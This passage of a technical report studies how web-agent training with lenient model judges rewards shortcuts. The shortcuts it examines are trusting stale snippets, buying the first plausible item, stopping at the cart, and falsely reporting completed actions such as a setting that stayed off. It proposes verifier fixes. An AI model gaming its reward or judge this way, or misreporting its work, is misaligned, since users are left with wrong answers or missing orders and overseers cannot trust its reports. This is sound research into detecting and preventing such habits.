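In a later audit, the coding agent tests the rule in a real browser. Before opening any detail page, it runs the search a user would naturally type and looks for the answer in the rendered results. If the answer is there, the agent moves it to a detail page or another suitable view. Product names may keep details such as size or colour only if the real site treats them as part of the product's identity.

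After this change, an agent that answers from the results page has to guess. In the hardware-store example, if guesses were almost never right, the snippet agent's average reward would fall from 0.60 + 0.40*f* to about *f*. Guessing would earn more than opening the page only if the judge passed more than 80% of the guesses. The judge should also pass fewer guesses because no snippet on the screen would support the answer, though it might still pass some.

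The audit also requires result cards and detail pages in the copies to agree, so the agent never sees an outdated snippet and can't learn to check for one. It may instead learn that results pages don't contain the answer, which is true of these copies but often false on the live web. It could then go back to trusting snippets when it sees real search results. Adding some outdated snippets to the copies would train the agent to check them, provided the reward penalized the agent for repeating one.

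### Checking which pages the agent opened

A verifier can also check which pages the agent visited. The scripts in *WebHarbor* can use the website's access log to require visits to the pages that a task depends on. The system stores this log where the agent can't change it. In the holiday-hours task, such a script would fail the attempt even if 8 pm happened to be right.

Trainers can do something similar on a live site without the store's server logs, because they control the browser and can record every address it loads. They could label the tasks whose answers change often and, on those tasks, give no reward unless the agent opened a page on the store's site before answering. This check would take little compute and would not depend on the judge detecting a missing visit in a long history.

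An agent can open a page without reading it. If the rule only required a visit, training could teach the agent to open the store's page for one step and then report the snippet anyway. A stricter check would save the text of each opened page and compare the answer with it. The updated page would contain 5 pm and not 8 pm, so an answer of 8 pm would fail because it did not match the page. The comparison would need to handle different wordings, and it would miss hours that the store had posted as an image.

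Visit checks can also reject good work, for example when an agent finds the current hours on the shopping centre's website. A list of acceptable sources would help, but someone has to write it for each task. It is also unknown whether such a check changes what an agent learns. *WebHarbor* logged its scripts' results during training but did not use them in the reward, so its agent earned the same reward whichever pages it opened.

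### Paying the agent to read

Trainers could instead reward reading directly, for instance with a small bonus for each page the agent opens. Wan and colleagues note that several earlier research agents used hand-written rewards that accounted for tool use. The risk is that the agent opens pages only to collect the bonus.

More reading doesn't guarantee better answers. He and colleagues found that a warm start on long attempts raised a 7-billion-parameter model's tool calls on HotpotQA from 2.95 to 9.23, while its accuracy fell from 52.0% to 46.1%. In the examples they examined, the model made repeated or irrelevant queries and then overlooked the correct evidence among all the text it had collected.

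The repeated-answer method tells the agent when an answer is wrong and lets it look for a better one. It doesn't reward calls themselves, so further reading increases the reward only if it leads to a better answer. But the feedback comes from comparing each submission with a known answer, which trainers seldom have for a live website.

A narrower bonus might work better there. The trainer could give it once per attempt, and only if a page the agent opened contained the fact it reported. Opening ten pages would then earn no more than opening the right one. The trainer could omit the bonus for facts that rarely change, so that agents would not be at a disadvantage for answering from a good snippet.

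## Choosing the first plausible item

An agent that opens product pages can still choose badly if it settles for the first product that seems to fit. For example, when a user asks for the cheapest phone case of a certain kind, the agent may search, click the first result, see that it is the right kind and add it to the cart. Everything on the product page may match the request, but the agent never checked whether another case was cheaper. It may then choose the colour and check out carefully, so the attempt doesn't look rushed.

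### Why "cheapest" is hard to judge

Most conditions in a shopping task concern a single item. A lamp's page shows its color and star rating, so one screenshot can prove either. But "cheapest", "closest" and "best-rated" also depend on all the other items. Proving that a lamp is the cheapest one that qualifies requires showing that every cheaper lamp fails another condition, and that evidence is on pages the agent has already left.

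Vague conditions also make judging harder. Andrade and colleagues give the example of adding the least expensive opaque phone case to a cart. A judge has to decide how opaque a case must be before it can determine which cases to compare on price.

For a worked example with invented listings, suppose the user wants the cheapest desk lamp that is black, dimmable and rated at least four stars. The shop lists six lamps in this order:

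| Lamp | Colour | Dimmable | Rating | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $38 | Black | Yes | 4.6 | Cheapest |
| $27 | White | Yes | 4.5 | Black |
| $45 | Black | Yes | 4.7 | Cheapest |
| $22 | Black | No | 4.4 | Dimmable |
| $31 | Black | Yes | 4.3 | None |
| $19 | Black | Yes | 3.6 | Four stars |

Only the $31 lamp is right. If the results page shows just names and prices, a careful agent could sort by price and open the lamps from the cheapest up, rejecting three before it reached the right one. At one action per step, that takes 11 steps, including the search, cart and done actions, compared with four for an agent that takes the first lamp listed.

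The judge that Yang and colleagues used in training would receive three recent screenshots of each attempt. These would show the sorted results, the $31 lamp and the cart for the careful agent, and the unsorted results, the $38 lamp and the cart for the hasty one. Both sets would include cheaper lamps that the agent didn't buy, with no screenshot showing why. The action history includes the careful agent's extra clicks, but the browser's messages mostly record what the agent clicked and where it landed, so they may not show that the $19 lamp had only 3.6 stars.

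A judge that required proof in the screenshots would therefore fail both attempts, and one that gave the agent the benefit of the doubt would pass both. If both pass, the hasty agent has the advantage, because each of the careful agent's seven extra steps risks hitting a broken page and brings it closer to the step cap.

### A judge that checks three conditions out of four

Suppose the judge checks three of the four conditions properly and skips the other. Which lamps it passes depends on the condition it skips:

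| Skipped condition | Lamps it passes | Wrong lamps passed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | $31, $38, $45 | 2 of 5 |
| Black | $27, $31 | 1 of 5 |
| Dimmable | $22, $31 | 1 of 5 |
| Four stars | $19, $31 | 1 of 5 |

If the shop listed the lamps in random order, an agent that always took the first one would be right one time in six. A judge that skipped the price comparison would pass it half the time, and one that skipped any other single condition would pass it a third of the time. In the order shown above, the judge that skipped the price comparison would pass the hasty agent every time.

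The price comparison is also the condition a judge is most likely to skip, since it can't be checked from a single page. The judge would make this error consistently, and so keep rewarding agents for choosing the first plausible item.

### When the first result is the right one

The habit also shows up in recorded attempts. In the example of agreement bias described earlier, the agent put the first search result in the cart and the judge accepted it as the cheapest. Andrade and colleagues describe a second attempt in which the agent bought the first result, and this time the benchmark's own script passed it too. The script checks part of the website's state against fixed rules, so it accepts the right purchase however the agent chose it. Presumably, the first result was the item the script checks for.

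A verifier can therefore reward this habit as well, wherever the site's default order puts the right item at the top. The purchase succeeds on that task, but the habit will fail on a shop that sorts by popularity or puts advertised products first. Andrade and colleagues point out that people can easily see this problem but that it is hard to write rules for, because strict rules reject valid solutions and permissive ones may encourage brittle behaviour.

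Their judging method asks the model to describe what a good attempt would involve before it sees what the agent did. This judge marked the first-result purchase as a failure because the agent had not checked that the item was the cheapest. That verdict is an error when measured against the script, but it might be a better training reward because it would stop rewarding lucky guesses. However, some correct purchases would earn no reward.

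In another attempt, the agent received this judge's feedback while it was working. The judge rejected a hasty choice that the benchmark would have accepted. The agent then looked for and confirmed the attributes the user had asked for, and completed the task.

### Missed filters and conditions

Agents often fail to narrow down a list properly, even without any sign of a lenient reward. Xue and colleagues analysed the errors of OpenAI's Operator on Online-Mind2Web and found that 57.7% involved using the wrong filters or sorting, or using none when the task needed them. Navigation errors were the next most common, at 19.6%. Operator was still the best of the six agents at using filters, and often went back to add one it had missed. It had particular trouble with numbers and dates, where it overlooked limits or set the wrong range.

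The other agents relied heavily on keyword searches, often ignored requirements, and sometimes claimed to have met conditions that they had not. Most also tended to commit to one approach straight away, taking about as many steps as a person on the tasks they completed. Human annotators labelled these attempts, so the results do not depend on a model's leniency. Xue and colleagues tested finished agents rather than following one through training, so the results do not show a learned habit. But they suggest that a typical agent already overlooks conditions before a lenient judge can reward it for doing so.

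Tasks with several conditions seem to be especially difficult. DeepShop has 150 shopping tasks that require agents to search, compare and choose among products under several constraints. Yang and colleagues collected these scores, in per cent, from earlier reports:

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI computer-use preview | 70.9 | 58.3 | 24.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 66.4 | 31.3 | 11.6 |
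| Gemini computer-use preview | 88.6 | 57.3 | 62.0 |

The first two agents scored far lower on DeepShop than on the other benchmarks, but Gemini scored slightly higher on it than on Online-Mind2Web. Blocked pages on shopping sites could explain some of the low scores, so the drop doesn't reliably measure how often agents missed conditions.

Yang and colleagues' 4B agent gained about 15 points on DeepShop during reinforcement learning. An agent that had only learned to take the first plausible product would probably not improve that much, unless DeepShop's judge was lenient in the same way as the training judge. This is possible because DeepShop's GPT-4o judge grades the final response, and a response that names a suitable lamp at $38 may look complete.

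### More text about conditions

The agent's reasoning also provides some evidence that it was not learning this habit. If it were learning to pick the first product it saw, one might expect it to write less about the task's conditions, but it stated more often during reinforcement learning that they had been met. Yang and colleagues call this condition proof, and say that it was already present early on and that training amplified it.

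Their measure searches the reasoning before a step's first tool call for certain wording. A step counts if a verb such as "meets" or "satisfies" appears shortly before a word such as "criteria", or if the agent writes something like "first condition". It also counts if one sentence combines such a verb with a specific limit, such as "under $50" or "within 5 miles".

This wording counts whether it appears in an approval ("This sofa meets all the criteria"), a rejection ("this sofa does not meet the criteria") or only a plan ("I need a sofa that meets all the criteria"). The rejection is much better evidence of real checking than the approval, because an agent that takes whatever comes first has no reason to reject anything.

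The search also misses some claims. The agent's reasoning at the end of the dentist attempt contains none of the listed verbs, so that step would not count. If the agent had written that the dentist "meets the requirements", the step would have counted, even though the dentist was in the wrong town.

The measure is even less informative for comparisons, because it covers limits and features, such as a maximum price or gluten-free food, but not superlatives such as "cheapest". An agent could open the $38 lamp, correctly note that it is black, dimmable and well rated, and buy it. It would have checked three conditions and still taken the first plausible item, so condition text and hasty choices could easily increase together.

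### Fewer steps, higher shares

Part of the increase may come from attempts becoming shorter. The measure is the share of steps that contain a phrase, and the average attempt fell from 14.0 steps to 8.9. If every attempt contained exactly one statement that the conditions were met, usually just before the done action, the share would rise from about 7% to 11% without any extra checking.

The effect is large for two of the other tracked phrases. Based on the shares given earlier and the average number of steps, summaries of what the agent had already tried went from about 2.0 to 1.9 per attempt over 80 rounds, and diagnoses of obstacles went from about 2.0 to 2.1. The agent wrote these phrases about as often per attempt as before, but in fewer steps. The same may be true of condition proof, and a count per attempt would show whether it is.

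Reinforcement could also spread the wording even if it does nothing useful. The judge never reads the agent's reasoning, but GRPO reinforces every word of a passed attempt, so any phrase that tends to come just before an answer will become more common.

Some of the checking also appears to be real. Yang and colleagues describe two long shopping attempts, one for a pair of brown Birkenstock clogs and one for the cheapest black leather sofa with at least three seats and four stars. When filters or sorting didn't work, the agent inspected products directly. It went back to the results when one candidate proved unsuitable, and finished only after verifying the required attributes. An agent with a fixed habit of taking the first item would not have gone back. But the team chose these two attempts as examples, so they show that the agent can check products carefully, not how often it does.

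The agent sees only the current screenshot, but it also keeps all its earlier reasoning as a kind of memory. When the team trained a version without that earlier reasoning, success fell from 65.0% to 41.3% on Online-Mind2Web, but only from 63.3% to 54.7% on DeepShop. If the reasoning helped mainly by keeping track of a task's conditions, the loss would probably have been larger on DeepShop, where the shopping tasks have many conditions. The reasoning seems to help in other ways too, such as keeping a record of what the agent has already tried.

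Overall, the condition text is weak evidence that the agent became more careful, and it says very little about whether the agent compares items.

### Testing whether the checks are real

The simplest test would be to take every statement that an item meets a condition and look for the relevant fact on a page the agent had already seen in that attempt. If the agent writes that the lamp is dimmable but has opened no page that lists this feature, the claim has no basis in what it read. It would help to count approvals, rejections and plans separately, and to count the same claims in final answers, which the judge does read.

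A stronger test would change the website. A researcher could let the agent choose a lamp on an offline copy, reset the site, lower that lamp's rating to 3.6 and run the task again. An agent that checks ratings should choose another lamp, while one that writes the usual sentence without checking would buy the same lamp and again say that it met the requirements.

Changing only the order of the listings would test directly for first-item selection. The researcher could run the task six times, putting a different one of the six lamps above at the top each time. A careful agent would choose the $31 lamp every time, while an agent that always took the first lamp would choose six different ones. An agent that took the first lamp it found acceptable would choose more than one lamp but fewer than six, and its choices would show which conditions it was ignoring. If it bought the $38 and $45 lamps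 when each came first, but never the white one, it would be checking colour and ignoring price.

Repeating the runs at several stages of training would show whether an item's position was gaining influence over the agent's choice. Benchmarks usually include only one run per task, which isn't enough to tell a careful choice from a lucky one.

### Near misses on rebuilt websites

Trainers who build their own websites can make the first plausible item likely to be wrong. *WebHarbor* prompted its coding agents to include, for each task, one to three items that meet every condition and at least five that belong to the right category but fail exactly one condition, such as price, size, colour, date, brand, location or availability. Full matches may make up no more than half of the results. The near misses must look realistic and allow a meaningful comparison, so the agents may not pad the list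 with unrelated products.

The six lamps are about the smallest set that satisfies this rule. At the other extreme, three full matches and five near misses would make 37.5% of the listings correct, so the limit of half matters only when the search leaves out some of the near misses. The prompts require a natural search to return at least six items from several relevant subcategories. They also forbid giving away the answer through the order of results, which addresses the problem in Andrade and colleagues' example, where taking the first result was enough to satisfy a script.

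Adding near misses to a site can reduce the reward for hasty choices even if the judge stays lenient. Suppose five of six lamps meet all four conditions, the sixth fails one, and the judge forgets one condition at random each time. An agent that picks a lamp at random would be right 83% of the time, and the judge would pass a quarter of its wrong choices, for an average reward of 0.875. If only one lamp met all the conditions and the other five each failed one, the same agent would average 0.375. A careful agent that found a correct lamp in 60% of attempts and otherwise ran out of steps would average 0.6, less than the hasty agent on the first site and more on the second.

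That result depends on the judge missing different conditions. The *WebHarbor* rule doesn't require the five near misses to fail in different ways, so all five could be lamps that fail only on price. A judge that never compared prices would pass all five, and the hasty agent would earn a full reward each time. A script that checks prices against the shop's database would catch them all. Spreading the failures across conditions would help the judge, but some near misses would still get through.

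Another option is to require the agent to report its comparison. In one task on *WebHarbor*'s copy of Airbnb, the agent must compare the two cheapest cultural tours in New York by price, minimum age and activity level, book the cheaper one, and report the comparison. An agent that booked the first tour it saw would have to invent the other tour's details, which a script could check. This works only partly on live websites, where a judge might accept invented details if its screenshots don't include the tour's page.

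The *WebHarbor* experiment can't show how much the near misses contributed, because they were one of several changes. The team could isolate their effect by training two agents on the same copied sites, with the near misses removed for one of them, and then testing both on shops with shuffled listings.

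## Skipping the last step and the check that it worked

In a state-changing task, an agent may leave out the final action, such as placing an order or saving a setting, or take that action without checking whether it worked. The site records nothing until the final click, so an agent shopping for a lamp can do every earlier step correctly and still leave the user with no order. An agent that stops too soon in an information task still gives the user an answer that might be right.

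### A full cart looks like a purchase

In the VisualWebArena attempt that Andrade and colleagues describe, the agent put the first search result in the cart without comparing prices. It also never checked out, so the user would not have owned the product even if it had been the cheapest. The judge still passed the attempt.

The judge could have given a more suitable verdict of partial success, which the team's standard prompt offered for an agent that had done most of what the task required. The team counted that label as a failure.

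The mistake is easy to make because a cart page and an order confirmation both show the product's picture, its price and a total. A filled-in booking form shows the same name and dates as the confirmation page that should follow it. To fail the attempt, the judge has to detect a small omission, such as a missing order number.

Telling the judge to rely on the page instead of the agent's answer helps only a little. Andrade and colleagues tested an earlier judge design that did this for tasks that change content on a site. Its prompt told the judge to examine the action history and the final page and to disregard the agent's answer. On the VisualWebArena tasks, this judge passed 47% of failed attempts, compared with 53% for the team's own prompt. Those rates cover every kind of task, so the rate for unfinished purchases could be higher or lower.

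On a live shop, an agent in training may also be unable to finish a purchase, because checkout usually requires an address and a payment card. An agent without them gets stuck at checkout and receives a reward of 0, while one that stops at the cart may pass. No attempt at such a task can truly succeed, so every pass is a false positive. If the judge passes one attempt in five, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.0, and training reinforces the decision to stop at the cart.

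Many impossible tasks can get into training if trainers don't filter them out. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes generating tasks for a 7-billion-parameter web agent. Without a filter, up to 29% of the proposed tasks were impossible to complete or verify. Some asked the agent to make a phone call or apply for a credit card.

### The setting that stayed off

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that took the final action but did not check that it had worked. The user wanted "Do Not Disturb" mode turned on in an Ubuntu desktop. The agent opened the right panel and clicked the switch, but the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The team could not tell whether the panel had timed out or the click had missed. The agent reported that the mode was on, but it was off.

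No screenshot showed the switch after the click, so a judge with only the recorded attempt would have had to guess. Cui and colleagues used a second agent as the judge and let it operate the same computer. The judge starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the first agent's actions, looks at earlier screenshots if it needs them, and uses the computer only if the record isn't enough to decide. In this case, it saw a notification on the desktop, which should not have appeared with the mode on. It then found the panel, where the switch was still off, and ran some commands to make sure.

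The first agent could have reopened the panel in a step or two. Checking a task is often much easier than doing it, since a page such as the order history can show whether a purchase went through. On desktop tasks, Cui and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 55.9% of the time and took 28.5 steps on average. When the same model acted as the judge, it was right 83.1% of the time and took 17.4 steps.

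Their results also show how much depends on evidence outside the record. The shares below are for attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human reviewers had corrected the benchmark's labels, and the share of failures passed is estimated from the precision and recall the team reported.

| What the judge could use | Successes passed | Failures passed |
|---|---|---|
| The last screenshot | 73% | about 23% |
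| All actions and the last 15 screenshots | 90% | about 24% |
| The record and the computer itself | 95% | about 11% |

A fuller record helped the judge recognise successful attempts, but it still passed about as many failures. Similarly, extra screenshots in *WebVoyager* reduced only the number of successes wrongly marked as failures. The judge that could use the computer passed half as many failures. It also followed a different procedure, but the access itself seems to matter, because the judge's accuracy against the benchmark's scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5% without the tools for operating the computer.

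### How little checking earns

Even a perfectly accurate reward gives an agent only a weak reason to check its work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a submitted form takes effect 90% of the time and otherwise fails without a clear message. An agent that submits the form and stops succeeds 90% of the time. A second agent checks the result and repairs half of the failures, which would raise its success rate to 95%. But it loses 2% of those successes because it runs into a broken page or the step cap during the extra steps, so it ends up at 93.1%.

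Under a verifier, the agent that checks its work therefore earns 0.931 and the agent that doesn't earns 0.90. Under a judge that passes every real success and a share *f* of the unnoticed failures, the agent that doesn't check earns 0.90 + 0.10*f*, which is more than 0.931 when *f* exceeds 31%. GPT-4.1 passed 36% of failures of all kinds in Andrade and colleagues' tests, and unnoticed failures should be harder than average to detect, since the record looks much the same whether or not the form went through.

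Yang and colleagues' agent could also easily miss a failure. Because it can chain several tool calls in one step, it could save a form and move to another page without seeing an error message, and the browser would still report the click as a success.

### Comparing the database before and after

A verifier with access to the site's database does not need to rely on how a page looks. The scripts in *WebHarbor* compare a copy of the database saved before the attempt, which the agent cannot access, with one saved afterwards. They identify the rows the agent added, changed or deleted, and require the requested change and no unrelated ones.

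One of its tasks, on a copy of the property site Compass, asks the agent to log in and send exactly one inquiry about selling a home. The agent has to use the contact details in the user's account and leave the account itself unchanged. These are the verdicts that the rules would give for four possible attempts:

| What the agent did | Change in the database | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in the form and stopped | None | Fail |
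| Submitted the form once | One new inquiry | Pass, if the answer is also right |
| Submitted it, missed the confirmation and submitted it again | Two new inquiries | Fail |
| Edited the account's phone number, then submitted the form | One new inquiry and a changed account | Fail |

A form that is filled in but never submitted may look complete in a screenshot, but it leaves nothing in the database. The rule against unrelated changes matters most when an agent repeats an action because it didn't check whether the first try had worked, which on a real site might mean ordering two lamps instead of one.

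The comparison measures only the result, so it can't distinguish an agent that checks from one that submits the form, never looks at the next page and happens to succeed. Both make the same change to the database. *WebHarbor* partly addresses this by making the check part of some tasks. In one, the agent has to leave a review for a cleaner and then reopen the cleaner's profile to confirm that the review is there. Others require the agent to report a confirmation code, which it can't know until the booking has gone through. An agent trained on such tasks is rewarded for checking, but it might not check when the instructions don't mention it.

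### Gains on transactions and stateful tasks

*WebHarbor* also reports the types of task on which its agent, trained on copied sites, did better than the one Yang and colleagues trained on live sites. GPT-4.1 sorted the test tasks into types, and the scripts scored them. On WebArena, the *WebHarbor* agent led by 21.4 points on transactions and 10.5 on stateful operations, which change something the site stores. On the *WebHarbor* test set, it led by 13.3 points on tasks that require logging in, 12.6 on navigating several pages and 10.8 on stateful operations.

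The agent trained on copied sites had a large lead on the tasks where a skipped final step would do damage, but its lead on stateful operations was only slightly larger than its lead on everything else. It was ahead by 8.4 points on WebArena as a whole and by 10.3 on the *WebHarbor* test set. Only the transactions stand out, and there may have been few of them. A gain of 21.4 points could come from three extra successes in 14 tasks, or six in 28. The reported significance tests cover the overall difference on each benchmark, not the separate task types.

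Most of the lead also comes from the other agent scoring below the warm-start model, since the agent trained on copied sites barely beat that model on either benchmark.

As with the total scores, lack of practice is a simpler explanation than a learned habit. Yang and colleagues could hardly have let their agent practise buying things, because tens of thousands of training attempts on real shops would have placed real orders. None of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks requires a login, and *WebHarbor* found only one among WebVoyager's 643 that asks the agent to sign in. By contrast, 448 of the 3,518 tasks in the full *WebHarbor* collection are purchases or bookings.

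The gains on logging in and navigation also fit this explanation. Both usually come before the final action, so an agent that had only learned to skip that action should not have done so much worse at them. An agent that rarely practised logging in might never reach the last page.

WebArena's results by site also fail to show a habit of skipping. These are the numbers of tasks that each agent solved with automatic login, worked out from the published percentages:

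| WebArena site | Tasks | Warm start | Trained on live sites | Trained on copied sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 55 | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| Shop administration | 57 | 14 | 12 | 19 |
| Forum | 26 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Code hosting | 56 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Map | 32 | 6 | 3 | 7 |

Training on live sites did not reduce the agent's successes on the code-hosting site, where tasks include creating files and replying to other users, but it halved them on the map, where people mostly look up places and routes. The drop on the forum is consistent with the agent failing to submit its posts, but it is only four tasks.

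The shared reward is also evidence against a learned habit. Both agents trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts from three screenshots, so the agent trained on copied sites had much the same opportunity to learn that stopping at a full cart earns a pass. If the judge had often passed such attempts, that agent might have picked up the habit too, yet it did better on transactions. However, an agent could finish a purchase on the copied sites, so genuine successes may have earned enough reward to keep the habit from spreading. A lenient judge may therefore do most of its damage on sites where an agent can't finish the task.

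*WebHarbor*'s records could explain much about why purchases fail. For each failed purchase, the final database shows whether the agent left an item in the cart, and the log of visited pages shows whether it reached the checkout. Many carts with items but no order would suggest that agents skip the last step, while many attempts that never got past the login page would suggest a lack of practice.

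### Agents that stop on purpose

Some agents leave a purchase unfinished because their developers trained them to. Awadallah and colleagues trained Fara-7B to stop at "critical points," where it is about to do something binding that needs the user's permission. These include using personal details to complete a purchase or reservation, sending an email or job application for the user, and doing anything hard to reverse. When booking a flight, for example, the agent reaches the critical point after it finds the flight and before it pays.

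Fara-7B learned to stop at critical points by imitating example attempts that a group of models produced. At every step of these attempts, a supervising model checked whether the browsing agent had reached a critical point. If it had, the supervisor ended the attempt, even if the agent would have continued. It disabled every action except stopping so that the agent would write down its own reasons for having to stop, which Fara-7B could learn from.

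About 4,400 of the examples are attempts to reserve a table or order food that the team's verifier models had counted as successful. Because the team strictly enforced the rule, success on these tasks would usually have meant filling in the details and stopping. The last screenshot could look just like one from a purchase that an agent had carelessly left unfinished.

A database check can't distinguish the two cases either, and it would fail both. In Awadallah and colleagues' flight example, the agent stops even though the user has asked it to book, so the login and booking instruction in the *WebHarbor* tasks may not be permission enough. Reinforcement learning with the database check as the reward would probably teach an agent like Fara-7B to stop asking. Under a judge that accepted every full cart, the agent could keep stopping to ask, but it would get the same reward for claiming that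 it had placed the order when it hadn't.

### Telling a deliberate stop from a skipped step

The agent's final message is the best place to start. An agent that stops on purpose should tell the user that it hasn't placed the order and ask whether to go ahead. The database and the log of page requests then help to separate the remaining cases:

| What happened | What the agent reports | What the site's records show |
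|---|---|---|
| Deliberate stop | The order is ready but needs approval | Item in the cart, no request to place an order |
| Skipped final action | The purchase is complete | Item in the cart, no request to place an order |
| Final action not checked | The purchase is complete | A request to place the order, but no order |

For the last case, an evaluator could also borrow a check from the pipeline behind Fara-7B. After each action, the supervising model compares the screenshots from before and after, and decides whether the action explains the difference. In the "Do Not Disturb" attempt, the whole panel disappeared after a click on a switch, which should have raised doubt. The supervising model judges this separately from whether the task is complete and whether the agent has reached a critical point, so an evaluator can see which of the three went wrong.

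Some final messages won't make clear why the agent stopped. It might report only that it added the lamp to the cart, without claiming to have bought it or asking for approval. The evaluator could then repeat the task with clear permission in the instruction, such as "place the order with the saved card and don't ask me first". An agent that had stopped out of caution should now finish, but one that habitually stops at the cart probably would not. Giving permission only after the agent has stopped is a weaker test, because the reminder would prompt a careless agent to finish too.

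Permission to continue past a critical point doesn't work equally well for every agent. Awadallah and colleagues note that Fara-7B has no training data for what comes after a critical point and may not behave as expected there. If it failed at the checkout after getting permission, the missing training data might be the only reason.

A better test uses actions that need no permission. One *WebHarbor* task on its copy of YouTube asks the agent to post a comment on a video and save the video to the Watch Later list. A careful agent might ask before posting the comment, since that means speaking publicly for the user, but it would still save the video, which is private and easy to undo. An agent that often does neither and reports that it has finished is skipping steps.

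As with the other habits, we can attribute these false reports to training only if they become more common as training goes on and the agent could complete the same actions earlier in training.

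## Ways to correct the reward

The corrections below change the judge or the reward, so trainers could apply most of them on live sites. Rebuilding a website, for instance by moving answers off the results page or adding near-miss products, removes one shortcut at a time and is only possible for trainers who control the site.

Researchers can test a correction by counting the judge's mistakes on recorded attempts or by training an agent with the corrected reward. Only the second test can show whether the agent avoided a shortcut habit, because an agent may still learn to exploit the judge's remaining errors during training. Most published figures are for the judge's accuracy.

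### Stating the criteria before seeing the attempt

Self-grounded verification, Andrade and colleagues' remedy for agreement bias, queries the same model twice. In the first query, the model receives the task and the opening screenshot and describes in general terms what a good attempt would involve. In the second, it receives the full attempt and that description and gives a verdict. Andrade and colleagues hypothesize that writing the description in advance gives the model an impartial standard.

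All 14 model configurations caught more failures with this method. These are four of them, tested on the same web and desktop attempts as before:

| Judge | Failures passed, ordinary prompt | Failures passed, criteria first | True successes passed, ordinary prompt | True successes passed, criteria first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 35% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 94% | 88% |
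| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 13% | 86% | 85% |

In the invented example of the careful and the hasty agent, rushing earns more reward when the judge passes wrong endings at more than a quarter of the rate at which it passes true successes. Stating the criteria first brings GPT-5 well below that threshold and GPT-4.1 almost exactly to it, while the other two judges stay above it. Results look worse on web tasks alone, where the share of failed attempts that one judge passed fell from 53% to 29%, still about a third of its rate for true successes.

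The method should work best when an agent skips steps. A description of how to buy the cheapest phone case would probably mention comparing prices and checking out, so an attempt that did neither would be easy to spot. The method should help less when an agent relies on out-of-date snippets, because "find the store's closing time" describes both a hasty attempt and a careful one.

Andrade and colleagues also had the judge give an agent feedback while it worked. On VisualWebArena, the agent succeeded on 45% of tasks without feedback, 46% with feedback from the ordinary judge and 54% with feedback from the criteria-first judge. On the desktop tasks, the figures were 22%, 24% and 27%. The feedback steered the agent without retraining it, so these gains don't show what the agent would learn if the same verdicts were its reward.

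*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* provides some evidence from trained agents, using a similar idea to choose examples for imitation. The model that invents each task also writes a hint about how to recognise success. For one forum task, the hint is that the user's comment must appear on the post's page, which would expose an agent that typed a comment but never submitted it.

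Agents trained on 600 tasks solved 37.8% of a WebArena test set when the judge had used the hints to pick the examples, and 35.4% when it had not. That difference is about nine of 381 tasks, less than one standard error. Dropping the hints changed 21.3% of the judge's verdicts, but the paper's account of 144 of those changes contradicts itself, so it is unclear whether the hints made the judge stricter. Training on every attempt in the full data, including those the judge had marked as failures, lowered the score from 41.5% to 37.0%.

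### Requiring several verdicts to agree

A trainer can also query the judge several times and reward the attempt only if every verdict is a pass. This is stricter than a majority vote, which barely helped in Andrade and colleagues' tests. A majority vote would reward a failed attempt that the judge passed six times out of eight, but a unanimous vote would not.

Requiring unanimity helps more when the verdicts are more independent. On the desktop tasks, a single verdict passed 37% of failures and 97% of true successes. If three verdicts were independent, all three would pass 5% of failures (0.37³) and 91% of successes. On the web tasks, all three would pass 15% of failures and 73% of successes. Either pair of rates would remove the hasty agent's advantage.

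However, the judge seems to give largely the same verdict each time it evaluates the same attempt. If its verdicts were independent, a majority of eight would have caught about 77% of the failed desktop attempts, with ties split evenly. The majority caught 62%, about the same as a single verdict. If the judge always repeated its verdict, requiring unanimity would have no effect.

Unanimity should therefore catch mistakes that the judge makes only some of the time, such as overlooking one condition in a long list. It would do little about the hardware store's old hours, since every query would include the same misleading screenshot. Giving each query different screenshots might make the verdicts less alike, but the judge could then reject good work when a query lacks the key page. These calculations concern only the judge, and an agent trained under the rule could still learn the shortcuts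 that fool the judge every time.

### Asking about problems before success

The judge in *Structured Distillation* answers four questions in a fixed order: whether the agent repeated actions without making progress, whether it did anything unnecessary with unintended side effects, how close to optimal the attempt was, and whether the task succeeded. This order is meant to make the judge consider possible problems before it commits to a verdict.

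The paper doesn't compare putting success last with any other order. Andrade and colleagues' results suggest that rearranging a prompt has limited effect, though they didn't test this particular order. Across 28 prompt designs, some of which shuffled the criteria or reworded the labels, an ordinary judge called an average of 70% of attempts successful, while the scripts passed 57%. With the criteria-first method, the average was 56%.

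The choice of questions may matter more than their order. Questions about loops and side effects direct the judge to unwanted actions, such as ordering two lamps, but the four shortcut habits mostly consist of skipping necessary steps. An agent that buys the first lamp it sees has no loops or side effects, and its short attempt may look optimal, so the judge could reach the last question with three favourable answers already written down. A question such as "On which page did the agent check each condition?" would suit these habits better.

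Only the judge's answer about success decides whether an attempt becomes a training example, so the agent can learn from an attempt with harmful side effects if the judge calls it successful.

### Keeping the check up to date with the agent

An agent changes during training, so a judge tested on the agent's early attempts may be easier to fool later. One remedy is to retrain the judge on recent attempts, but the new labels have to come from a source that catches the agent's latest shortcut. Yang and colleagues trained a small judge to copy GPT-4.1, and retraining it on more GPT-4.1 labels would only make it a closer copy, so it could still miss shortcuts that GPT-4.1 misses.

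Zhang and colleagues kept the judge unchanged and maintained a list of yes-or-no questions that changed as the agent trained. Each question applies to certain pages and checks for a sign of progress or failure. The agent's original model, before its new training, answers them for each attempt. A question affects the reward only while its answers agree well enough with the scores that a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.6, gives the agent's current attempts. From time to time, the system adds new questions that separate the best recent attempts from the worst.

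The reward for each step is

step reward = judge's score + β × max(0, question score)

where β sets the weight of the questions, whose combined score runs from −1 to +1. Because the added term is never negative, the questions can't cancel a false pass. If the judge scores a hasty purchase as 1 and the questions give it −0.8, its reward is still 1. A careful purchase with the same judge's score and a question score of +0.6 would earn more, though, and training compares steps taken on the same page in different attempts. The questions could therefore still favour care, as long as some attempts in the group were careful.

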